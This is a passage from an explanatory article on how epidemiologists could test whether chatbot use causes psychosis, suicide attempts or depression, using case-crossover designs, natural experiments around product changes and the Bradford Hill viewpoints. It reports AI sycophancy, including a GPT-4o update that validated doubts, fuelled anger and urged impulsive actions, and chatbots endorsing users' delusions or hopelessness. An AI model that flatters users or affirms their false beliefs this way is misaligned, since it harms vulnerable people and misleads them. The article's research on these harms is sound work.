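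A short gap between the windows limits the bias from the general trend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 900 million in February 2026, a growth rate of about 1.4% a week. If long late-night sessions became more common at that pace, using a control window one week earlier would inflate the ratio by about 1%, while using one a year earlier would roughly double it.

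Constant use creates another bias. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days in a row. The true rate ratio was 4.0, but the standard regression gave odds ratios as high as 7.8. The Mantel-Haenszel method removed the bias. Even with this method, someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night is exposed in both windows and contributes nothing to the estimate. For such people, it would be better to define exposure as a session that is unusually long for them.

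### The self-controlled case series

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* credits Farrington with introducing the self-controlled case series in 1995. The method, which he developed for vaccines, starts from the exposure instead of the event. The researcher takes people who had the event and compares their event rate during exposed time with their rate during the rest of a fixed observation period.

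Suppose that 100 people each had a first manic episode during a 360-day period, and that each had used a chatbot intensively for 36 of those days. If the timing were unrelated, about 10 episodes would fall within the intensive days. If 25 did, then:

rate ratio = (25 / 36) / (75 / 324) = 3

Because the method also uses time after the event, the event must not change later exposure or cut the observation short. A manic episode may change later exposure, since families and hospitals sometimes take the patient's phone away. A suicide ends both exposure and observation, so nobody knows whether the person would later have used a chatbot intensively.

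Mishandling the time before exposure can reverse a result. Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022), in *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures*, analysed strokes and Covid vaccination in France. Almost a third of the patients died during the 96-day study, and many survivors postponed their vaccination. The vaccine appeared to increase or reduce strokes depending on how the standard method treated the time before vaccination.

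Their solution was to ignore any exposure after the stroke and to count every patient's observation time up to the planned end of the study, even if the patient had died. This method also works when the event is death, but the researcher has to know, when each risk period begins, how long it will last. A risk period defined as the two weeks after someone installs a companion app would meet this requirement, but a spell of heavy use would not, because its length isn't known until the person stops.

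*Death following partner bereavement* could use the standard method even though its outcome was death, because a partner's death is recorded whether or not the patient is still alive. The date a company replaces a model is also available after a user has died. But if everyone gets the new model on the same day, the method can't separate the model's effect from the effects of the season or anything else that happened that month.

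For suicide, the case-crossover design is simpler because it uses only the period before death. *Discharge from mental health service admissions as a short-term causal risk factor* (2026) applied it to national register data on 731 adults who died by suicide within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital.

### Harms with a clear starting time

A case-crossover study best suits harms that happen suddenly and might follow one intense session, such as a suicide attempt or an act of violence. It is poorly suited to delusions that form slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and stresses that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

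Aquilina's patient had been sleepless and confused for seven days when she reached hospital, but her chat log went back three months. If the researcher compares her last week with the week before, she drops out of the analysis because she was chatting in both. If the control window is four months earlier, she counts as exposed only in the hazard window, but much else in a 13-year-old's life may have changed in between. *A data visualisation method for assessing exposure misclassification in case-crossover studies* notes that the estimate depends on the choice of windows, and no choice is satisfactory for her. Many accounts in the Human Line Project survey have the same problem. Morrin and colleagues found a median of 12 months of chatbot use and four months of symptoms among those who gave a duration.

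Ms. A, the woman searching for her dead brother, fits the design better because she started using a chatbot only days before her first episode. She would count as exposed only in the hazard window, even if lost sleep had caused the whole episode.

### A study that hospitals could run

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case-crossover study or a self-controlled case series of chatbot harms. A case-crossover study of suicide attempts looks feasible, and could work like this:

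- Outcome: suicide attempts that bring people to emergency departments, with the time of each attempt. Survivors can consent to the use of their chats.
- Logs: staff ask every such patient for a time-stamped export from each chatbot they use, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot.
- Windows: the 24 hours before the attempt, compared with the same day of the week two, three and four weeks earlier.
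- Intensity: minutes of active conversation after midnight, with the threshold for a long session fixed in advance. Raters who don't know which window they are reading also code whether the chatbot endorsed hopeless or delusional statements.
- Negative-control exposure: time spent on videos and games in the same windows, according to the phone's own records.

A negative-control exposure should respond to the same confounders as the real one without causing the outcome. If sleepless people use their phones more, late-night video will also have a raised odds ratio. Suppose the ratio is 3 for chatbots and 2 for video. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.5, which is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect but still an imperfect one. Chatting takes time away from watching videos, so the video ratio may be too low. Someone in despair may also prefer a chatbot to a video because a chatbot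 can reply to them.

It might be more informative to compare long sessions in which the chatbot endorsed the person's hopelessness with equally long sessions in which it didn't. Epidemiologists call this an active comparator, and Bots and colleagues recommend it to address time-varying confounding and reverse causation. The comparison still would not establish causation, because the chatbot may be more likely to endorse hopelessness on nights when the person already feels worse.

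Asking every patient matters because selective recruitment can create an apparent effect. Suppose 21 patients had a long session only in the hazard window and 21 only in the control window, so the true ratio is 1. If staff recruit all of the first group because their chats are still open on their phones, but only seven of the second, the estimated ratio becomes 3. Patients who refuse to share their logs could cause a similar bias.

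The study would also have to be fairly large. With one control window, detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 takes about 200 people who had a long session in only one of the two windows. If 40% of patients fall into that group, as in the earlier example, the study needs about 500 patients who use chatbots. Using three control windows would reduce that number somewhat.

### Product changes as natural experiments

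A product change can serve as a natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens. If a company makes its chatbot more flattering on a Thursday, those who were about to fall ill that week didn't cause the change. Researchers can then compare the rate of harm before and after, using an interrupted time series:

rate at time t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × (time since the change)

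Here b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the trend.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusually exact dates for the release and withdrawal of a GPT-4o update. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

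Most users therefore had the new version for about four days. At a rate of 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, about 68 would be expected in that time among 25 million users in one country. If the update raised the rate by 20%, there would be 14 more, but such counts typically vary by about eight by chance. Pooling records from many countries would help, though doctors seldom know the exact day a psychosis began; suicide attempts are easier to date.

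Before launch, OpenAI also ran a better experiment than the public release, an A/B test that compared a small number of users who received the update with users who received a different version. The company looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, but it doesn't mention health outcomes, and a small test would have included very few serious ones. A larger test linked to hospital records, with users' consent, would provide the randomised comparison that case reports lack.

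On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Only paying users got this at first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that the release excluded the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Paying users there got it from 8 May, switched off by default, according to Devicebase's *Github connector for deep research for Plus/Pro/Team* (2025), a repost of OpenAI's notes. Free users began to get a lighter version on 3 June.

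For four weeks, Britain could serve as a comparison for the United States. If emergency visits for mania rose by 12% in the United States and 8% in Britain, the increase attributable to memory would be about 4% (1.12 / 1.08 ≈ 1.04), assuming that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. The sycophantic update came out during the same four weeks. If it reached both countries, its effect should cancel out of the ratio, unless memory made the sycophancy worse, which OpenAI says it did in some cases.

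National figures would dilute any effect, because hospitals don't record who pays for ChatGPT. If one user in 20 paid and memory doubled the risk for them, cases among all users would rise by only 5%. But researchers could repeat the comparison with other features that reached Europe late. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list several, including custom instructions, which reached paying users elsewhere on 20 July 2023 and users in the EU and Britain on 21 August.

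OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying users who objected. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that 27% of posts on that Reddit forum in the following week contained complaints about the change, and at least 30% of those posts involved emotional attachment or support. Two other studies used the switch as a natural experiment, but neither measured illness. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined users' attachment to the old model, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) ran an interrupted time series analysis of the mood and topics of posts in a forum for people with AI partners.

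A study of crises after the withdrawal would be hard to interpret, because the withdrawal removed a possibly harmful product that people had come to rely on. Crises might rise for a few weeks because of the loss, even if they fell later.

The final withdrawal, on 13 February 2026, affected far fewer people. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even if that meant 900,000 people, at the worldwide rate fewer than two of them would die by suicide each week, so national statistics wouldn't reveal even a doubling of those deaths. These users had also chosen to stay with the old model, and OpenAI had announced its removal two weeks in advance.

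In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reports that it first limited these chats to two hours a day, with further reductions to come. The full ban applied from 25 November, according to eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the ban affected about 10% of 20 million users.

Researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the ban, since both groups go through the same winter and see the same news. Emergency visits for self-harm would be a better outcome measure than deaths, which are too rare in a group of two million. Some teenagers will have got past the age checks or moved to another chatbot, so the study would estimate the effect of the ban rather than of giving up chatbots.

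In all of these studies, researchers should compare people by date and region, not by the model they used. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post explaining that the system may switch models mid-chat when the conversation becomes sensitive or emotional. A more cautious model could then look dangerous because the system switches the most distressed users to it.

### Why reported harms cluster in mid-2025

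Of the 185 accounts in the Human Line Project survey, 86 give a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. Product changes might explain this timing. Morrin and colleagues suggest that it may merely reflect growing use, but they note that the sycophantic update and expanded memory both arrived in April.

The update alone is a poor explanation for six months of cases, because it lasted only a few days. It could have started some delusions that surfaced later, but then more delusions should have begun in late April than in the weeks just before or after. The survey's dates give only the month and year, which is too coarse to check this. Expanded memory fits better because it stayed in place. If it was responsible, cases should have risen later in Europe than in North America, but only 26 of the 185 accounts came from Europe, and not all of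 those give a date.

Growing use can't explain the whole pattern either, since use kept growing after September while the reported cases did not. The survey's timing could explain it more simply. The form was open from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, and people need time to recognise a harm and find a support group. Suppose harm began at the same rate every month, and people filled in the form between two and eight months later, with each month equally likely. Then 69% of the reported cases would have started between April and September 2025, even if nothing about chatbots had changed.

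Publicity may have strengthened the pattern. Among r/ChatGPT posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", Dai and colleagues found that the share discussing psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. Someone who fell ill in 2023 had much less reason to suspect a chatbot and may never have looked for a form to report it.

Dai and colleagues also found that posts about therapy and emotional attachment began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, almost a year before the April update. Harm that takes many months to develop could therefore appear in mid-2025 even if nothing changed that spring. Researchers can't distinguish such delayed harm from the effect of the survey's timing without other data, such as hospital records, which date psychotic episodes whether or not anyone blames a chatbot and cover the years before the survey form existed.

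## The Bradford Hill viewpoints applied to chatbots

Nobody has yet published a within-person study of chatbot harms, so anyone judging general causation has to combine several kinds of weaker evidence. The best-known guide to doing this is *The Environment and Disease*, a January 1965 address by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. Hill asked when doctors who find an association, meaning that an illness is more common among people with a certain exposure, can conclude that the exposure causes the illness.

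Bradford Hill suggested examining an association from nine viewpoints: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not want them treated as rules, and he thought that none could settle the matter alone and none was indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether another explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect, or better.

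Hill started from an association that was clear-cut and too large to attribute to chance. Research on chatbots and psychosis has not reached that point, because nobody has compared how often otherwise similar heavy and light users develop psychosis. Surveys have found associations between chatbot use and depression, suicidal thoughts and mild psychotic symptoms, which are much more common than the outcomes in most case reports.

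### Strength

Chimney sweeps once died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as men who did not work with tar or oil. Smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers. A confounder could explain ratios like these only if it were so closely tied to both the exposure and the disease that researchers could hardly miss it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers, and Hill conceded that diet or lack of exercise might more easily explain a difference of that size.

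The ratios for chatbots are small. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 20,847 people how often they used AI. Among daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else, a ratio of 1.24. After adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.29 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.46).

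An ordinary confounder could produce a ratio of this size. Suppose that loneliness doubles the risk of depression, and that half of daily users are lonely but only a fifth of other people are. If AI has no effect at all, the ratio will be:

(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25

The association with suicidal thoughts is stronger. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 and classed 99 as heavy users of AI for mental health support. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (1.49 to 3.95), after adjustment for depression and anxiety symptoms. But the survey counted only conversations about mental health, and people with suicidal thoughts have more reason than others to start these conversations.

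For psychosis, the nearest equivalent is Buck and Maheux's (2026) *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. It used a questionnaire that screens for early symptoms such as odd beliefs and fleeting hallucinations. Among AI users, 22.0% of those with high scores used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those with low scores, an odds ratio of 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83). People who had never used AI had about the same average score as people who had. We would expect a difference if merely trying a chatbot often caused symptoms. However, only 106 people had never used one, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

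### Consistency

An association is more convincing when different researchers find it in different places and by different methods. The results for mood vary. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that how often students used AI was unrelated to depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for programming, for whom the association was a little larger. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, but that among the users, those who depended on it more were lonelier.

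These studies measured different exposures, so they do not really contradict one another. Perlis and colleagues asked about "artificial intelligence" in general, which could include software other than chatbots. Their finding and the Chinese one could both be right if the purpose of use matters more than the amount.

Record searches at two large health services found similar rates of psychosis possibly worsened by chatbots. The Danish search of psychiatric notes found 11 patients among nearly 54,000 (0.02%) whose delusions chatbot use may have worsened. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

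The agreement between the Danish and American figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams relied on what staff had chosen to write down and could both be wrong for the same reasons. Hill warned that repeating the same kind of study can repeat the same error, and gave the example of a researcher who asks patients about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him can postpone a hernia operation, but he has to go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer. Ulcer patients will therefore report more crises than hernia patients, however many hospitals repeat the study.

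Bergson and colleagues also write that their figure converges with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, but the two figures differ fivefold and measure different things.

### Specificity

Hill's strongest example of specificity concerns about a thousand workers and pensioners from nickel refineries in South Wales. Over ten years, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when national rates predicted one, and 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, when the rates predicted a fraction of one. Deaths from other cancers and other causes were about as common as expected. A general confounder such as poverty would have raised deaths from many causes, not just two.

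Chatbots show little of this pattern. Reports link them to delusions, mania, suicide, eating disorders and loneliness, and in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily users also had more anxiety and irritability. One would expect this range of problems if unhappy people use AI more, or if heavy use damages sleep and friendships, which affect almost everything. Social media use did not explain the association with depression, so that association is at least not a general effect of being online a lot.

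Within psychosis, the case reports describe delusions more often than hallucinations. This fits a causal explanation, because a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs should affect beliefs most. However, the pattern may also reflect which cases get noticed, since a delusion about a chatbot makes people suspect the chatbot, while a patient who only hears voices may never have their phone checked.

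Hill did not insist on specificity, the expectation that a cause produces only one disease. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, so a doctor who required specificity would have wrongly ruled out milk as a cause.

### Temporality

A cause has to come before its effect. Hill made none of his viewpoints compulsory, but later writers generally treat this one as essential. Surveys that question people only once cannot show which came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression.

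Studies that survey the same people repeatedly have found effects in more than one direction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots had more social anxiety at the next survey, and that social anxiety predicted loneliness. But over one of the two intervals between surveys, feeling supported also directly predicted less loneliness.

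*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used old Reddit posts to reconstruct what happened before and after people started using a companion chatbot. The study identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" (Replika is a companion app) and collected everything each person posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups included people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

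Yuan and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among users. In an invented example, posts suggesting suicidal thoughts rise from 2.0% to 3.0% of users' posts and from 2.0% to 2.4% of the comparison group's, so the estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. They found that language of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased in Replika users' posts relative to those of similar people.

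The method removes stable differences between the groups, but not the effect of something that happened to users around the time they joined. Replika users also wrote more about grief afterwards. Replika almost certainly did not cause deaths in their families, so bereavements and break-ups may have led people both to Replika and to despair. Some may have been grieving for Replika itself, since an update can change a companion's personality. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) investigates the effects of such a change. Joining a forum about companions also gives people a new place to write about loneliness. Because the start date is the date of a user's first post, some people may already have been using the app for months.

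There is even less evidence on suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no study that had followed young people over time to see how talking to chatbots affects their risk. The order of events is therefore known only from individual cases, in which the person had often been unhappy before using the chatbot.

### Biological gradient

If an exposure is harmful, more of it should usually do more harm. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 of every 1,000 non-smoking doctors, 0.57 of those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked more. Hill thought such a steady rise added a great deal to the evidence.

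In the chatbot surveys, symptoms do not rise steadily with use. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, Perlis and colleagues found that people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. In the survey of young adults, high psychosis scores were associated with more frequent use but not clearly with longer sessions (odds ratio 1.32, interval 0.84 to 2.08). The result for session length is some evidence against the idea that very long conversations cause the harm, although the longest category began at only 30 minutes.

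Even a clear dose-response gradient would not rule out reverse causation, because people may talk to chatbots more as they become more ill. This is less of a concern for smoking and lung cancer, because early lung cancer does not make people start smoking.

Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the dose at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned each person a level. A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. A gradient in such a trial cannot come from unhappy people choosing a warmer chatbot.

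### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

A causal claim is plausible if there is a believable mechanism. Hill thought we should not demand one, because what seems believable depends on what people know at the time. Vermin spread typhus, for example, but a nineteenth-century essayist mocked the idea that a ship's passenger might catch it from them.

For chatbots, a plausible mechanism is too easy to find. Everyone understands how flattery might mislead somebody, so it can be offered as an explanation after almost any outcome. Rejection can be offered too. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, describes three who said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. If both flattery and rejection can explain a crisis, plausibility adds little until a theory predicts which of them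 is harmful, and to whom.

Coherence means that the causal explanation fits what is already known about the disease. Lung cancer increased as smoking did, and was more common in men, who smoked more. If chatbots contribute to psychosis, it should have become more common since 2022, but the rise could be too small to detect. Suppose a country of 60 million has 15,000 first psychotic episodes a year, 1% of its people are heavy chatbot users, and heavy use doubles their risk. Heavy use would then add about 150 episodes a year, but the count typically varies by about 120 by chance alone. A flat national trend would therefore rule out only a much larger effect.

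The sex difference is no more helpful. In the Vanderbilt study, 19 of the 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis were men. But men are more likely to use AI every day, and 15 of the 17 patients who had used a chatbot without harm were men too.

Analogy supports a causal claim when something similar is known to cause similar harm. After thalidomide, Hill thought doctors should accept weaker evidence against another drug in pregnancy. For chatbots, the result depends on what they are compared with. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes behavioural addiction, which would suggest that heavy use can destabilise a vulnerable person without any chemical. Perlis and colleagues compare AI with social media, where two randomised trials found that a short break reduced depression and anxiety only very slightly. Neither analogy fits well, because slot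 machines and news feeds do not discuss a user's private theory and agree with it.

### Experiment

Hill expected the strongest support for causation to come from experiments, or from near-experiments in which someone removes the exposure and the harm becomes less frequent. Randomisation deals with confounding because which chatbot a person gets depends on chance rather than on illness.

The best experiments on sycophancy are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the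 researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (0.81 to 1.26). They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). The written replies had larger effects, increasing conviction by 2.07 and 1.55 points. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

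In one experiment, telling half the participants that a person had written the reply made no significant difference. A flattering friend would presumably have the same effect, but flattering friends are less common than flattering chatbots. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a belief after a single conversation. It does not show how either chatbot compares with no chatbot, because the sycophantic one may have raised people's conviction or the other may have lowered it. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the team deliberately chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, in which people could change their minds. Believing that you were right about a quarrel is very different from believing that your dead brother is sending you messages, and nobody knows whether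 the effect is stronger, weaker or the same for a belief of the second kind.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Longer trials have measured mood and social life. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

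Loneliness fell slightly overall, but so did time spent with other people. Since every group used a chatbot, the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who chatted for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to chat, so the trial is no better than a survey at showing whether longer use caused these outcomes, though news stories could easily present the link as a result of the experiment.

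Even the comparisons between groups need care. Fang and colleagues found that people who used voice were less lonely than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent chatting. But the type of chatbot affected that time, with people averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, a text user is unusually keen but a user of the expressive voice is typical, so comparing them brings back the differences between people that randomisation had removed.

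The dose was also tiny, averaging 5.3 minutes of ChatGPT use a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Allan Brooks, who became convinced of his levitation formula, spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT. The trial is fair evidence about short daily chats but provides almost none about chatting through the night without sleep.

### Trials that found benefits

Some experiments have found that chatbots help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that loneliness fell both after single sessions and in a longer study. The researchers also compared their companion with an assistant that showed no empathy, to test whether people benefit because they feel heard. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, concludes that structured therapy chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term, though earlier trials were often small and differed in method. The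 evidence for general companions is weaker.

Trials of therapy chatbots often compare them with a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no attention, so the benefit may come partly from having something to do every day. A chatbot that delivers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy is also a different exposure from a general chatbot that will discuss anything for hours. These trials refute the claim that talking to a machine is always harmful, but they don't establish whether ChatGPT is safe.

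Most of the evidence that chatbots reduce suicidal thinking comes from users' own reports. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (3%) volunteered that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. They were answering an open question, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. These reports have the same weakness as reports of harm. Suicidal thoughts often pass, so nobody knows whether the 30 would have stopped having them without Replika.

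### What trials are too small to measure

Suicidal thoughts, loneliness and conviction are common enough to study in an ordinary trial, but psychosis and suicide are too rare. At a rate of 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, one would expect about 0.02 episodes in a four-week trial of 981 people, or one episode in about 50 such trials.

The table gives the approximate size a one-year trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk at the conventional 5% significance level. The first figure comes from the survey by Ueda and colleagues, in which 18% of people had thought about suicide in the past year.

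| Outcome | Share affected in a year without the exposure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 18% | 90 |
| First psychotic episode | 0.025% | 94,000 |
| Death by suicide | 0.009% | 260,000 |

No ethics committee would allow a trial designed to double participants' risk of suicide, but researchers could recruit people who already use chatbots and are at high risk of psychosis, and give half of them a more cautious model. If 10% would normally develop psychosis within a year, about 430 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 5%. The result might not apply to people at low risk, but most of the published concern is about vulnerable users.

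### Cause or colouring

People who think that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis describe a feedback loop. Tong and colleagues begin with someone who is lonely and anxious. They draw on psychological research in which a delusion starts as an attempt to explain a strange feeling, and is more likely when the person blames something outside themselves. Friends usually offer more ordinary explanations, but a lonely person has fewer friends and turns to a chatbot that tends to agree. The belief then feels shared, and the person withdraws further, until they talk to almost no one but the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that chatbots sometimes invent facts, which can give the belief apparent evidence as well as approval.

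Independent evidence supports several links in this loop. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that agreement strengthens conviction, and the chat logs of people with delusions are full of agreement. In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of 28 patients (29%) who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. If chatbots merely gave delusions a modern theme, one might expect the proportion of first episodes to be similar in both groups.

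The opposite view is that the illness would have developed anyway and the chatbot only gave the delusions their subject. Tong and colleagues favour the loop, but they leave this possibility open and provide some of the best evidence for it. People with psychosis have built the latest technology into their delusions for more than a century. Anxiety, depression and irritability also usually appear two to four weeks before the delusions do, and someone in that phase has good reason to start confiding in a chatbot. When the delusions arrive a few weeks later, the log will show ordinary chat gradually becoming delusional, even if the chatbot had no influence on the illness.

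The Vanderbilt records support this view too. Two raters sorted the 28 patients into Torous's categories, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had triggered new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, so even patients having a first psychotic episode had usually had a psychiatric illness before.

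The high share of first episodes may also reflect patients' ages and how staff learn about their chatbot use. Patients with AI-associated psychosis had a median age of 27.5, against 36.5 for those who only had delusions about AI, and younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be ill for the first time. Age does not explain everything, because the patients with harmless chatbot use had a median age of 29 and only 3 of those 17 were in a first episode. The remaining difference may arise because staff take a long history when someone first becomes psychotic, but are more likely to hear about harmless uses, such as getting recipes, after years of appointments.

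The timing of the cases is also inconclusive. Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues point out that this model was known for sycophancy. But that period made up 23 of the 40 months searched, and by then many more people were using chatbots and hearing about their dangers.

The two views mostly concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The present evidence makes it fairly likely that chatbots worsen an existing illness in some users. The claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic rests on a handful of cases, and colouring alone could explain many of the others.

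A study could separate the two views by comparing how illnesses develop, not what the delusions are about. If chatbots affect only the content of delusions, high-risk users given a cautious model should fall ill as often and as early as other high-risk users, and recover no faster, though their delusions might feature AI less. If the loop is real, users given the cautious model should have fewer, later or milder episodes.

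### Can the viewpoints support any conclusion?

A fair objection is that people could use the nine viewpoints to support whatever they already believed. A campaigner could cite the heavy users' odds ratio of 2.56 as strength, the Danish and American records as consistency, and the experiments on flattery as experimental evidence. A chatbot company could call the same odds ratio weak, the records unreliable and the experiments irrelevant to psychosis. Hill's approach allows both readings because he gave the viewpoints no weights and set no threshold for inferring causation.

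Specialists have made similar complaints. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects*, which applies the viewpoints to weight-loss drugs, acknowledges that such evaluations are "narrative and interpretative". *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues that some of the viewpoints are of little use because they depend on many further assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, to judge coherence by whether national psychosis rates fit a chatbot effect, one has to know what the rates would have been without chatbots.

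Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, reply that the fault lies with people who turned his address into a checklist. They point to his warning that systematic error is often larger than random error, which applies directly to the surveys on chatbots. With 20,000 respondents, random error is a minor concern, and a bigger sample would reduce it further without correcting the systematic error.

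Epidemiologists can better answer the objection with triangulation, which means comparing results from methods whose likely biases differ. Hill had already given "a good deal of weight" to similar results from quite different methods. Suppose a causal claim seems as likely to be true as false, and two studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the studies have unrelated weaknesses, the odds that the claim is true rise to 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. If one bias could have produced both results, the second study adds almost nothing and the odds stay near 3 to 1. Triangulation is harder to manipulate than a checklist if researchers state in advance which way they expect each method to be biased.

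The claim that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a user's belief does well on this test because experiments and chat logs both support it and have different weaknesses. In the experiments, the participants' health could not have determined which chatbot they got, but the conflicts were minor and the chats short. The chat logs cover severe delusions over many months, but an unrecorded cause such as sleeplessness could mislead anyone who analyses them. If the claim were false, it would take two separate errors to explain why both kinds of evidence support it.

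The claim that chatbots cause first episodes of psychosis is poorly supported. News stories, case reports and hospital records all start with a person who is ill and whose chatbot use someone else noticed, so they could agree with each other and still share the same error. The survey of young adults did not select people this way, but people with early symptoms may use chatbots more, which would also make chatbots look like a cause.

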